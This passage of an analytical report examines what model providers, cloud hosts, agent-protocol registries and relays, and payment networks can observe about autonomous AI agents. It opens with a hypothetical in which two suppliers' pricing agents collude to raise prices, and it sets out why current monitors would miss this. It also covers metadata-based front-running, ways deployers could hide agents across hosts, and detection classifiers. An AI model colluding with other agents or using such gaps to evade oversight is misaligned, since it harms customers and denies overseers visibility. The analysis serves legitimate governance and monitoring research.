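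The provider is unusually well placed to notice, because it handles both agents' reasoning. It could connect the two accounts from the text alone, because the price one agent sets appears in the other's input the next day. Thirty days of matches would be unlikely to be a coincidence. They would also show that the prices had taken effect, which a provider normally cannot confirm.

Short log retention could quickly prevent this. With 30 days of logs, a provider that looked at the end of the third month would see only the last part of the climb, and a month later it would see only two steady prices. If either supplier had zero retention, the provider would have only half of the pattern. The same would be true of each provider if the suppliers used different ones.

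Even a complete record might not show whether the agents colluded. Honest competitors also raise prices together when steel becomes more expensive, and the provider knows the suppliers' costs only if the agents mention them. Unlike an outside investigator, the provider could rerun the stored requests with a lower rival price and see whether each agent would undercut the rival, match the cut or punish it. This would show how the agents respond to each other, but courts might still disagree about whether those responses amount to collusion. Customers might also object to their provider experimenting with their business data.

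Current methods would probably miss the pattern. Anthropic's autonomy study analysed tool calls in isolation and discarded groups with too few customers, which protects privacy but would also remove a group of two. The announced monitoring systems do work across sessions, but the companies' examples are cyberattacks, biological weapons, stolen credentials and agents that ignore orders to stop. Under Anthropic's new design, a warning would go to the customer, here one of the suppliers profiting from the higher price. The two suppliers' logs could also be in separate cloud accounts, and it is unclear from the announcement whether the software would compare one company's logs with a competitor's.

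### The hinge purchase from A's provider

If the workshop calls the model directly and A's software passes on B's messages unedited, the provider's position looks like this:

| Measure | What A's provider has |
|---|---|
| Coverage | One end of the interaction, including all twelve messages |
| Depth | Full content, with A's reasoning, its tool requests and the results its tools report; no independent view of the payment or the marketplace order |
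| Identity | The workshop's API account, or the account of the firm that built A; B only by whatever name or address appears in the text |
| Delay | Almost none for automated checks, which can run during the call |
| Retention | Up to 30 days under OpenAI's default terms; under zero retention, only flagged material and the results of safety checks |

B is self-hosted, so it makes no calls that a model provider could log, and A's provider can learn about B only through B's customers. If B sold hinges to ten other workshops that morning, A's provider would have records only of the sales to agents that use its model, and the text of those records might not show that the buyers had all dealt with the same agent.

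## What cloud hosts can see

The model provider in the hinge purchase can read agent A's reasoning but cannot watch A's software run, because the software runs on A's cloud host. What the host can record depends on which service the workshop buys. The workshop could rent a machine and install A on it, use a managed service that runs agents for its customers, or pay for confidential computing, which hides the contents of a machine's memory from the host.

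### Renting a machine

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, used privacy policies and interviews with compute providers to list what hosts know about their customers:

| Record | Examples | Do hosts collect it? | Could a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses, times of access | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing | Type of machine, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
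| Cluster of linked machines | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Single machine | How busy its AI chips and their memory are | Some do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Workload | Code and data | Not normally | Not applicable |

Hosts also measure the data that enters and leaves their clusters, sometimes to bill for it. A typical network flow record contains the addresses at both ends, the time and the number of bytes. This is close to the message descriptor that Dangol defines, except that one record can cover everything the two ends sent over a connection. A's twelve messages to B could therefore appear as a single record.

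The host could technically see much more, because it controls the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical machine among several customers. It could read A's prompts and passwords from a copy of the machine's memory. The host's own policy and the design of its systems normally prevent this, which is why the last row of the table reads "not normally" rather than "never".

Whoever controls the operating system can get a similar view with less effort. The monitor built in *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) works from the kernel, the core of the operating system, and needs no changes to the agent. It intercepts the text of the agent's encrypted model calls and matches it with what the agent then does on the machine. The customer usually runs the operating system on a rented machine, so the workshop could install such a monitor. If the host runs the operating system, it could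 install one instead.

### Managed agent services

A managed service runs the agent's software for the customer and can record in detail what the agent does. Google sells one as part of its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. According to Google Cloud's documentation, its dashboards show how many sessions an agent has had, how many turns each took, which tools the agent called and how often those calls failed. A trace shows each step of a single session, with the inputs and outputs. A map shows which services each agent connects to, which gives the customer something like a communication graph centred on its own agents.

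The service also gives each agent its own identity. When an agent acts for a person, the audit log records both identities, and a label on the entry lets an auditor separate agents' actions from other activity. Because the platform assigns agents' identities in advance, it doesn't have to guess how many agents are behind an account, as model providers often do.

The customer has to set up the agent to send this data. Only Google's built-in components send it automatically. Two agents on the same service can therefore leave very different records.

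Google Cloud describes these records as tools for the customer's developers, auditors and security staff. Its overview of agent observability explains that customers can monitor prompts, responses and the data that agents exchange with tools. Neither document discusses whether Google's own staff may read the records. Google stores them on its machines, but a host's contracts can forbid it to open data it stores. AWS's rules for stored Bedrock traffic differ by model, so staff access may also vary within a single company.

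How much of a population an observer can see depends heavily on which customers' maps it can access. Each map covers only one customer's agents and their immediate contacts. Seeing a cascade that passes through fifty customers would require combining fifty maps, and only the host stores them all.

### Confidential computing

In confidential computing, the processor encrypts a protected area of memory, usually called a trusted execution environment or secure enclave, with keys that the host cannot obtain. The hardware can also sign a statement of which software it has loaded, which is called remote attestation. The host still knows who pays, how busy the machine is and which addresses it contacts, but it could not read a copy of the protected memory.

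This hides some of what a host could otherwise see, but it could also give outsiders evidence they don't have now. Heim and colleagues suggest that customers could use it to prove facts about their work without revealing code or data, though in 2024 they thought this still needed technical development. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) makes a similar suggestion. The workshop might, for example, prove that A runs a version of its software that logs every payment.

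Such a proof establishes less about an agent than about an ordinary program, because A's next step depends on text from a model at another company. Attestation of A's machine doesn't cover that model. The workshop could show that A logs its payments, but not that A will make sensible ones.

### The proposal to make hosts overseers

Chan and colleagues propose that compute providers, such as cloud hosts, help oversee agents that people run themselves. A large deployment gives its user a lot of influence, but it also uses a lot of computing power, which the host can notice. If the host can tell that the deployment consists of agents, it can ask the customer for proof of measures such as agent identifiers. Chan and colleagues also warn that, because a few hosts dominate the market, monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society.

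Heim and colleagues develop the general idea in more detail, but for a different target. They want hosts to secure systems, keep records, verify what customers do and cut off those that break the rules. Their subject is frontier AI, and they would ignore the vast majority of workloads. They estimate that a training run of 10²⁶ operations, then the threshold for reporting to the US government, would need about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days. Few customers could rent that much. (The executive order that set the threshold lapsed in January 2025, when the government rescinded it.)

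The proposal works for agents only if large deployments use a lot of computing power, their deployers rent it, and the host can tell agents from other software.

**Computing power.** If agents run their own large model on rented chips, more agents need more chips. This mostly isn't true when the model runs elsewhere. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured a coding agent that called a remote Claude model. On average, the agent used 13.2% of one processor core. Its software took up about 185 MB of memory, although memory use could peak at 2 to 4 GB when it ran tests or installed packages. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) reports even lighter agents, whose isolated workspaces each used 200 MB at their peak. All 512 workspaces together took 5% of one large server's memory.

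Some agents need much more processing power and memory. In *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) ran three kinds of agent on a machine in Microsoft's cloud, all calling a Google model. Average processor use was 14% for web searches, 22% for coding and 86% for answering questions from a large collection of documents. The index to those documents took up to 98 GB of memory, but several requests could share it, so each agent wouldn't need its own copy. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) also describes agent sessions as long and resource-intensive, with most of the work done outside the model. An ordinary server can still handle this kind of work, so a host that looked only for unusually large customers would miss it.

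**Renting.** Chan and colleagues expect deployers to rent computing because hosts have economies of scale and businesses already rent most of theirs. The cost argument is strongest for expensive AI chips, which an agent doesn't need if its model runs remotely. Coding agents already run on their users' own computers. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a security vendor's study in which 43% of nearly 10,000 developer environments ran two or more AI coding tools. Agents that sell have more reason to be on rented machines because they have to answer strangers at any hour, so the premise that deployers will rent is probably safer for them than for coding agents.

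**Telling agents apart.** Researchers have been quite successful at classifying the kind of work a chip is doing, which is a different task from telling agents apart. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used a classifier to detect whether an Nvidia chip was training a model. It was 98.2% accurate using nine readings, taken a second apart, of measures such as power draw, temperature and memory use, without access to any code or data. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) uses physical signals from the hardware to sort workloads first into AI and other work, then into training and inference (running a finished model).

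Neither classifier has a category for agents. An agent that runs an open-weight model on rented chips would count as inference, as would a chatbot or a speech transcription program. An agent that calls a remote model may run on a machine with no AI chip to take readings from.

Even accurate classifiers produce many false alarms when what they look for is rare. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other workloads. If a host applied it to 100,000 workloads, of which 1,000 were training runs, it would flag 989 correctly and about 3,030 by mistake, so about three out of four flags would be wrong. Heim and colleagues say that earlier classifiers with 95% accuracy may make too many errors if each flag leads to a report to a regulator. They add that researchers mostly ran the test workloads themselves, on a few types of hardware, and that real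 customers are more varied.

### Five thousand agents that think elsewhere

Suppose a trading firm runs 5,000 agents that negotiate with suppliers, each calling a model run by another company. If the agents are as light as the 200 MB workspaces, they need at most about 1,000 GB of memory, or half the memory of one large server. If they also write and test software, and the firm reserves 2 to 4 GB for each, they need roughly 80 to 160 machines with 128 GB each, an amount that many ordinary web businesses also rent.

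One of Heim and colleagues' methods estimates how much computation a customer uses by multiplying the speed of its rented AI chips by the hours it rents them and the fraction of their capacity it uses. The trading firm rents no AI chips, so this method's estimate is zero.

The model company does the heavy computing. If it rents from the same host, the host sees that load, but under the model company's account and mixed with calls from its other customers. The host could have records of both halves of the agents' activity and still be unable to tell which part of the load belonged to the trading firm.

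Network traffic is more promising, because the host could look for machines that keep connecting to a known model service. Canale and Soulis compiled a catalogue of 184 entries for such services, including address ranges that Anthropic uses only for its API. But other services share addresses with unrelated websites behind a content delivery network, and some agents reach their models through an intermediary with an unfamiliar name. Even a certain match shows only that the machine connects to a model, which it might use just to translate product descriptions.

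Looking only at behaviour, without identifying the service, doesn't help much either. Canale and Soulis point out that any agent can have a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service unrelated to AI. For example, a script that runs commands chosen by a model can look just like one that gets its commands from an ordinary web service. They tested this on a Windows workstation with 12 synthetic agents, 3 other AI components and 9 harmless workloads. Two rules based only on a program's connections and the commands it started flagged every twin. Their own detector, which also identified the remote service, flagged no twins and found every agent in most runs.

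That detector ran inside the workstation, where it could identify which program had opened a connection and what else that program had started. A host that only supplies the machine normally sees the connection but not the program. The test was also small, and when an agent worked intermittently, the detector caught it in only about one scan in three.

Finer measurements might help the host identify agents. In the *AgentCgroup* study by Zheng and colleagues, the coding agent alternated between quiet periods and bursts of memory use that lasted a second or two. In the most extreme task, peak memory was 15.4 times the average, compared with the study's figures of about 1.5 for short cloud functions and 2 to 3 for long-running web services. The study didn't test whether a classifier could identify agents from these bursts, and the document-search agents that Choi and colleagues measured had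 a much steadier load.

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) finds that the size, timing and order of encrypted packets can reveal which model a user is calling. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) identified which of 50 agents a person was using with 86.7% accuracy. However, they recorded traffic between users and agents, and trained their classifier on examples of each agent. The trading firm's host would see a different part of the path, need to capture individual packets rather than flow totals, and have no examples of a private agent to train on.

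The host could probably list the machines that call models often and ask their owners about them. Heim and colleagues suggest this for training, with customers declaring what they are doing and the host checking the declaration against its measurements. The trading firm might declare 5,000 agents, and the host could confirm that the traffic was plausible, but not that the number was right. A firm that didn't want to declare its agents could split them among five hosts. Splitting a training run this way is inefficient because its machines have to exchange large amounts of data, but agents that rarely communicate with one another can be split with almost no loss.

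### The hinge purchase from A's host

A runs on a single rented machine, so its host can observe one end of the exchange. The table compares what the host can record there with what a managed service could record if the workshop had turned on full tracing.

| Step | Rented machine | Managed service with tracing |
|---|---|---|
| A calls its model | Time and size of encrypted traffic to the model provider | Prompts, responses and the amount of text |
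| A searches the registry | A connection to the registry's address | The query and the result |
| A and B exchange twelve messages | Traffic to the content delivery network in front of B | The messages, as inputs and outputs of A's tools |
| A pays by card | A connection to a payment service | The payment request and what the tool reported |
| A files the order | A connection to the marketplace | The order as A sent it |

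With the rented machine, the host may not know that A was dealing with the hardware supplier, because the content delivery network uses the same addresses for many other sites. It could still learn the supplier's name if A looked up the address through the host's own directory service, or if A sent the name unencrypted when opening the connection. The host might also guess that a conversation was under way from the timing and size of A's uploads, which grow steadily because each model call repeats the earlier messages.

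The host knows more about identity, because it can see which account pays for the machine, and it can also switch the machine off. B is self-hosted, so the host has no account for it and can't switch it off. Confidential computing would change little in the rented-machine column, which contains only facts about traffic. In the managed-service column, it would protect A's data in memory, but not any trace that A sent to the host's ordinary storage.

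## Agent protocols: registries, gateways and exposed metadata

A2A is only a published standard, so the Linux Foundation, which hosts it, receives none of the messages that agents send. The same is true of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic developed and later contributed to the foundation. MCP specifies how an agent calls a tool, such as a calendar, database or payment service, through a program called an MCP server.

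Companies that run infrastructure for agent protocols can observe agents' activity. A registry operator answers an agent's search for a tool or another agent, and the agent then usually connects to it directly. A gateway or relay forwards messages, so its operator has a record of every exchange that passes through it. One company can do both. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) describes how Smithery, a commercial registry, also hosts MCP servers and puts them all behind a single login system. Smithery could therefore link an account's searches to its later calls. A protocol's author can also run a registry. Sohail describes the official MCP registry as curated by Anthropic, but that role only lets Anthropic see the registry's own listings and lookups.

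### An A2A task with its content encrypted

Suppose that in the hinge purchase A uses A2A to ask B for a quote, and that encryption hides their messages from everyone else. Following Dangol's account of an A2A task, outsiders could still record this:

| Stage | What happens | What outsiders can record |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | A searches the registry and finds B | Registry operator: the search, and that A looked up B |
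| Connection | A contacts the address on B's agent card | Network carriers and any relay: the identifiers of both ends |
| Request | A asks for a quote | Carriers and relay: the time and size of the message |
| Updates | B streams its progress, or A keeps asking for it | Carriers and relay: how often data passes, and how much |
| Notification (optional) | B sends an update to an address that A has supplied | Carriers and relay: A's callback address |
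| Completion | B sends its final answer | Carriers and relay: how long the task took and its total volume |

The registry operator can read A's search even if it is encrypted, because the search is addressed to the registry. The operator doesn't learn whether A then contacted B. The carriers can see that contact, though they may have only a rough idea of the reason for it. If they combined their records, the operator and the carriers would know that a furniture workshop looked for a hinge supplier at 9:02 and exchanged data with one for the next four minutes.

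A's later lookups could reveal more. Dangol gives the example of an agent that looks up a sanctions-screening service, then a payment-settlement service, then a contract reviewer. Anyone who saw those lookups could guess that the agent's deployer was preparing a cross-border deal.

Some newer ways of carrying A2A messages are designed to keep relays from reading them. SLIM, for example, encrypts messages from sender to recipient. But it routes them using a persistent name for each agent, so a relay could still map which agents communicate with each other over time.

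### How much the metadata reveals

The most detailed measurements are in Dangol's single-author preprint from June 2026. Dangol has released the code and data, so others can check the results.

In the experiment described earlier, Dangol ran the official A2A sample agents on separate servers and had them call real OpenAI and Gemini models. Dangol used three combinations of agents for each of the nine kinds of workflow. The classifier was 67% accurate, six times the accuracy of guessing.

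The classifier was almost as accurate without the stream of small messages an agent sends while its model is still writing. When Dangol merged each streamed reply into one observation, the average workflow shrank from 376 messages to 11, but accuracy fell only from 68% to 67%. The classifier relied on which kinds of agent took part, in what order, and how much data each sent back.

It also identified the exact combination of agents, out of 27, as often as it identified the kind of workflow. This helps explain why it did so badly on combinations absent from its training data, where it never correctly identified seven of the nine kinds of workflow.

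The sample agents in the experiment all worked under one coordinating program, so the results may apply less well to agents negotiating a price for two strangers. A negotiation could vary widely in length and might not leave such a regular pattern of messages.

Dangol sent six kinds of simulated workflow over a real A2A connection and tested whether a classifier could tell them apart from their metadata. Guessing would be right 17% of the time. The classifier was right every time using identifiers alone, 84% of the time using timing alone, 68% using message volume, and 45% using the number and order of messages. Hiding one kind of metadata didn't help much, because the classifier could use the others to get the same information. Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from by passing it through several relays, made each workflow take 22 times as long and still left the classifier 98%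 accurate. Accuracy fell to the level of guessing only when every workflow produced the same constant stream of data under fresh identifiers, which used 16 times the bandwidth.

Agents' metadata is no more revealing than that of ordinary software. Dangol ran the same kind of classifier on microservices, the small programs that call each other to run a large company's website. The classifier identified the type of activity 92% of the time for microservices, compared with 66% for agents. It was right 87% of the time after seeing only the first tenth of the microservice traffic.

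Dangol argues that agents differ from microservices in who can watch them. A company's microservices usually run on machines it controls, so the party best placed to analyse their traffic already knows what they are doing. When agents belong to different companies, their traffic crosses networks and relays that neither company runs. An outsider who recognises a task early may also be able to act before the agents finish it.

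### Acting before the task finishes

Acting on someone else's pending transaction before it goes through is called front-running. Dangol measures how much metadata helps with this by imagining an adversary who can intervene in a limited number of workflows and wants to pick the valuable ones. The capture ratio compares the adversary's choices with random and perfect ones:

capture ratio = (targets found using metadata − targets found at random) ÷ (all targets − targets found at random)

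The ratio is 0 for an adversary who does no better than chance and 1 for one who finds every target. On the traffic from the sample agents, it was 0.63 for an adversary who saw whole workflows and 0.41 for one who saw only the first fifth of each.

The experiment had 270 workflows. If the nine kinds were equally common and one kind was valuable, there would be 30 targets. An adversary who picked 30 workflows at random would find about 3 targets. An adversary with a capture ratio of 0.41 would find about 14, and one with a ratio of 0.63 would find about 20.

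These ratios measure how well the adversary chooses targets. Dangol separately tested whether it could reach them first by staging races between a victim's agent and an adversary. The victim's agent worked with another agent, then tried to claim something scarce from an agent that served whoever asked first. The adversary watched the victim's encrypted opening messages, guessed what the victim would do next, and tried to make the claim first. In three versions of the race, each run for 100 rounds, it won essentially every valuable contest. Blind guessing would have won 50%, 25% or 17% of them, depending on the version. When the victim padded its opening messages to a fixed size and sent them at regular intervals, the adversary's success rate fell to 53%, 26% and 18%.

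The races show that metadata alone can be enough to front-run an agent, but Dangol designed them so that the opening revealed what came next and the adversary could claim the same scarce thing as the victim. A network carrier that recognised the workshop's hinge order would gain nothing unless it could, for example, buy the last hinges before A did. A task's value also has to depend on what kind of task it is. If some hinge orders are worth $50 and others $50,000, an adversary that knows only that an order is for hinges can't tell whether to go after it. In Dangol's model, several adversaries watching the same traffic divide the gains among themselves.

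### Which companies stand in front of the endpoints

To see who might be in a position to watch as this kind of adversary, Dangol collected the 1,424 distinct remote addresses, or endpoints, listed in the public MCP registry and looked up whose network each belonged to. Cloudflare, a content delivery network, stood in front of 42% of them. Cloudflare, Amazon and Google together accounted for 75%, and the ten largest providers for 92%.

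Sohail found an even higher share behind Cloudflare, 65 of 76 reachable MCP servers (86%). But 56 of the 76 came from Smithery, which hosts all its listed servers under one domain. If all 56 are behind Cloudflare, as the shared domain suggests, 9 of the other 20 (45%) are too. That is close to Dangol's figure, although 20 servers is a very small sample. The date of Sohail's data is also uncertain. Sohail gives June 2025, but in *Same Name, Different Server*, a census of the official registry, Kraishan (2026) found no record from before September 2025.

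Both studies count endpoints rather than traffic, so an MCP server that nobody uses counts as much as one that handles a million calls a day. Suppose one popular endpoint received half of all calls and the rest were spread evenly over the others. Cloudflare would carry about 71% of calls if it stood in front of the popular endpoint, and about 21% if it didn't. Its share of endpoints would be 42% either way. Dangol says a company with 42% of endpoints observes a large fraction of all contacts. That may be true, but the crawl can't establish it.

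Dangol also calls these "agent endpoints", but an MCP server typically provides tools and need not be an agent. An agent that only calls tools doesn't need a public address, so it wouldn't appear in a list of endpoints.

The registry is missing many endpoints too. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security study of MCP servers, cites an estimate from Censys, an internet-scanning company, that more than 21,000 endpoints were reachable over the internet in May 2026. That is about fifteen times as many as Dangol found in the registry. Others can make similar counts. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) describes searching two databases of internet-connected machines for signs of MCP, then sending each candidate the protocol's opening message to see if it answered correctly.

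Even a scan of the whole internet would soon be out of date. *Exposed by Design* reports that 193 of 464 servers (42%) had become unreachable about three days after the researchers confirmed them. Scans also miss MCP servers that run on the same computer as the agent, because their messages never leave the machine.

### What outsiders can learn from public registries

Anyone can read the official MCP registry, so outsiders can study what is available to agents without access to agents' traffic. Kraishan downloaded the whole registry in August 2026 and found 21,643 servers. An entry can include a description, the software packages to install, remote addresses and publication dates, but not the tool definitions. A reader can therefore see that a server is described as handling invoices without knowing exactly what it lets an agent do.

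Researchers can try to get tool definitions from the servers, but 63 of the 76 servers that Sohail reached required a login. They can also look for published source code, from which Kraishan recovered 69,027 definitions.

Of the 8,900 servers in the registry with more than one published version, 370 had kept their name but moved a remote address to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor an agent already using the server could distinguish a routine move from a takeover. An observer who used these names to label a communication graph could treat two different operators as one.

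There are also many registries. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found 27 in a single directory, including one with more than 20,000 servers. The operator of one registry has no record of searches in the others.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) shows how much an outsider can learn by combining public sources. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, searched GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, for projects that mentioned MCP servers, and added those listed on Smithery. Stein then used a language model to remove entries that weren't MCP servers. This and other filters reduced 73,338 candidates to 19,388 servers offering 177,436 tools. Stein also used the model to sort the tools by subject and by whether they read information, analyse it or change something. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine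 learning each checked 100 tools, and they agreed with the model on whether a tool reads, analyses or changes things 81% of the time.

To estimate use, Stein counted downloads from two large public libraries of software packages between November 2024 and February 2026. The tools that people download differ considerably from those that developers publish:

| Type of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
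|---|---|---|
| Software development and other IT | 67% | 94% |
| Business management, finance and customer service | 18% | 4% |
| Tools that take actions, such as editing files or sending email | 36% | 65% |
| General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser | 14% | 45% |

Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the period, mainly because of tools that let agents control a browser or a computer. Commercial companies' own servers accounted for only about 5% of the tools but 45 million of the 78 million server downloads. An outsider who looked only at a list of published tools would get a misleading picture of what agents do.

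Even downloads are a rough guide to use. Stein could match them to only 3,854 servers, about a fifth of the total. A download doesn't show that an agent ever called the server, so Stein had to assume that each installation meant one use of every tool on it. Download counts also rise each time a developer reinstalls a server on a new machine, and they can miss a company whose agents call a remote server all day. Smithery's usage figures, which include some remotely hosted servers, suggest that these problems affect the results. IT tools made up about 80% of uses there, compared with 90% of server downloads.

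Public listings are probably more useful as an early warning. The number of MCP servers with tools for making payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Stein tested this kind of monitoring with the UK's financial authorities and suggests that regulators could use it to decide which companies to ask for more information. Regulators could see that agents' ability to pay was spreading, but not which agents had paid whom, because the listings describe tools and don't record interactions between agents.

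### Is there an observer in an open environment?

Reid and colleagues are more pessimistic than Dangol about what anyone can observe. They suggest that under federated governance, a platform operator that sits between the participants could map how agents influence one another and look for signs of trouble. But they argue that this doesn't work in open environments, where by default there is "neither the vantage point nor the operator". Dangol concludes from the crawl that a few cloud companies are already positioned to reconstruct much of the communication graph.

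When an agent calls an MCP server, the call passes through the company in front of the server. Based on Dangol's figures, Cloudflare could record an estimated 42% of these calls, along with the address each came from, if every endpoint were equally busy. The earlier formula for one-end coverage would give a higher figure, but it doesn't apply because Cloudflare would have to be in front of the receiving end to record a call.

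If agents also receive messages at endpoints distributed like those in the crawl, coverage is again much lower for a chain of five agents. To follow an instruction along the whole chain, an observer must be in front of the receiving endpoint at all four steps.

| Observer | Share of single calls | Chance of seeing all four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 42% | 3% |
| Cloudflare, Amazon and Google, with pooled records | 75% | 32% |
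| Ten largest providers, with pooled records | 92% | 72% |

These estimates assume that the steps are independent and that the 1,424 endpoints are representative, neither of which is certain. They still show how both claims can be partly right. Some companies can see a substantial part of an open environment, so it is too strong to say that no vantage point exists. But even the largest could rarely follow a cascade from beginning to end, which is the sort of event Reid and colleagues want to detect.

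Reid and colleagues don't rule out partial views either. They mention statistical methods that work with incomplete records and monitoring shared among organisations that volunteer, though they consider these methods early-stage.

Reid and colleagues are more convincing when they argue that no operator is responsible for monitoring. Dangol's crawl shows where monitoring could take place, but Cloudflare can sit in front of a server without separating agents' traffic from other traffic or looking for cascades. Pooling records would also require rival companies to agree on what to share and who would analyse it.

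### The hinge purchase from the registry

The registry operator is one of the first outside companies to learn that the workshop wants hinges, and learns this before B does. It receives A's search, the time, and the address or account A searched from. If A searches from its rented machine without logging in, the address may identify only the cloud host. The operator also knows which suppliers it showed A and, if A requested their details individually, which ones A considered.

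After that, A contacts B directly, so the operator has no record of the twelve messages, the price or the payment. If A looked up three suppliers, the operator couldn't tell which one got the order, or whether A bought anything.

The operator has a better view of B's other customers than A's model provider does. If ten other workshops found B through the same registry that morning, the operator would see all ten lookups, whichever models the workshops' agents used. It could notice a sudden rush to one supplier, although it wouldn't know how many lookups led to sales.

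Some planned registries would also collect information about agents' performance. Reid and colleagues describe Project NANDA, an MIT effort to build a network of registries that give agents reputation scores for qualities such as accuracy and timeliness. If one agent reported that another had delivered an order on time, whoever collected the reports would learn that the sale had gone through.

A deployer can also reveal less to the operator. Kraishan copied the entire MCP registry, and if the workshop copied this registry too, A could search it locally. The operator would know that someone had downloaded the list but not that they were looking for hinges. Even without a copy, A will already have B's address if the workshop reorders next month, so the operator will have no record of the second purchase.

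## What payment networks can see

The card network knows which supplier made the sale because agent A's payment goes through it, whereas the registry operator knows only that A looked up several suppliers. The network's record covers little else that passed between A and the supplier's agent. It identifies the payer as an agent only if A uses a scheme that marks agent payments.

### One card payment

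Suppose A pays $240 for the hinges with the workshop's card. The supplier's bank (the acquirer) sends a request through the card network to the workshop's bank (the issuer), which approves or declines it. If A types the card number into the supplier's checkout form, the purchase can go through without any of these companies learning that software made it.

Mastercard's scheme for marking agents is called Agent Pay. As Fourez (2025), in *Scaling agentic commerce with trust*, explains, Mastercard registers and verifies an agent before allowing it to pay. The agent then uses an "agentic token", a temporary credential tied to its identity, in place of the card number. Eco, a payments company, describes each token as limited to one session and one merchant. If A is registered, the three companies learn roughly this:

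| Company | Payer | Seller | Amount and time | That an agent paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The workshop, its own customer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mastercard | The card account behind the token | Yes | Yes | Yes, and which registered agent |
| Acquirer | A token, not necessarily a name | The supplier, its own customer | Yes | Yes |

The last column relies on Fourez's statement that tokens let every participant recognise when an agent is involved. Another company may also handle the token. According to PYMNTS's *Fiserv Integrates Mastercard Agent Pay Into Merchant Platform*, the payment processor Fiserv will request tokens on merchants' behalf.

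Mastercard can therefore connect two deployers but identify only one agent. B appears in the record as the supplier's merchant account, and the record would look the same if the supplier had sold the hinges through an ordinary website.

### How the schemes mark an agent

Mastercard's Agent Pay offers merchants two levels of detail. At the simpler level, the merchant's content delivery network checks a signature on the agent's web requests, and the agent enters its token in the ordinary card fields. The merchant doesn't have to write code. Merchants that connect to agents more directly can also receive "purchase intent data", which covers the contents of the cart, spending limits, how long the customer's permission lasts, and whether the agent was assisting a person or buying on its own. Fourez presents this data as an audit trail for merchants in disputes. It is unclear how much of the data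 Mastercard would keep.

A newer Mastercard standard, Verifiable Intent, combines the customer's identity, the instructions and the agent's action in a single record. AlgeriaTech's *The Infrastructure Problem Behind AI Shopping* reports that the standard shares only the minimum each party needs. A bank might be able to confirm that A had kept to its budget without seeing the rest of its instructions. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* reports that Google's general manager for payments described Verifiable Intent as compatible with Google's own scheme, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2).

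Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol marks the agent's web requests rather than the payment. According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, an approved agent signs its request and the merchant verifies the signature with the agent's public key. The protocol also defines signatures for recognising the customer and for payment, but carrying payment data is optional for agents. As Eco points out, the protocol moves no money, and merchants check signatures against a directory that Visa runs.

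The agent signs every request, so a merchant can recognise it while it is still browsing. Visa doesn't receive those requests. It might learn that a merchant had looked up an agent's key, but a merchant that kept a copy would have no reason to look it up again.

Both schemes were available by the end of 2026. Eco says Agent Pay reached all US cardholders in November 2025, which fits Mastercard's announced schedule. In November 2026 Visa was offering its specification and sample code to merchants and independent developers. Neither fact shows how many people have let an agent pay. A count of marked payments would be too low, because it would leave out payments that agents make with an ordinary card number.

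### Payments that anyone can read

x402 is a protocol for paying over the web in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar. Suppose B charges five cents for a technical drawing of a hinge. A requests the drawing, and B's server answers with the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", and its terms. A signs a payment authorisation. A company called a facilitator then submits it to a blockchain, a public ledger, and pays the transaction fee.

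Anyone can read the payer's wallet address, the recipient's address, the amount and the time on the ledger. The ledger doesn't record who controls either wallet, or what the payer bought, since the web request takes place elsewhere. It also doesn't label the payment as x402, so *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) identifies x402 payments indirectly, by selecting authorised transfers that known facilitators submitted.

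Researchers studied Base, one of the blockchains that x402 uses, over 280 days from September 2025 to June 2026. They found 140.3 million authorised transfers worth $772 million. Known facilitators submitted 136.7 million of these, worth only $44.1 million. Counting every authorised transfer as an x402 payment would therefore give nearly the right number of payments but more than 17 times the right value.

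Sellers are easier to identify than buyers because many advertise their wallet addresses in a public catalogue. Some agents also appear in ERC-8004, a set of public registries on several blockchains that give each agent an identity and a payout address. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted more than 170,000 registered agents on three blockchains, but only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file and at least one working service. An agent that only buys also has little reason to register a payout address.

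A deployer can still reveal a good deal by how it funds its agents. Ling and colleagues grouped wallets that had received money from the same source or had suspiciously similar addresses. Just over half of the payments came from the 112 busiest wallets when wallets were counted individually, and from just three operators after grouping. The ledger doesn't show the operators' legal names, but the exchange that first supplied the money may have them. In one large campaign, the wallets' first funds came from the exchanges Binance and Gate.

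### How much of the x402 traffic is genuine

A high number of payments on the ledger doesn't necessarily mean that many agents are buying things. Facilitators cover the transaction fees, so a company can pay itself millions of times at almost no cost. It may also have a reason to, since public rankings order services by how many transactions they complete.

The usual signs of fake trading don't work well here because real agents also run around the clock, make identical tiny payments and get their money from a shared account. Ling and colleagues therefore checked whether money ever reached anyone outside the payer's group of wallets.

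| Type of payment | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
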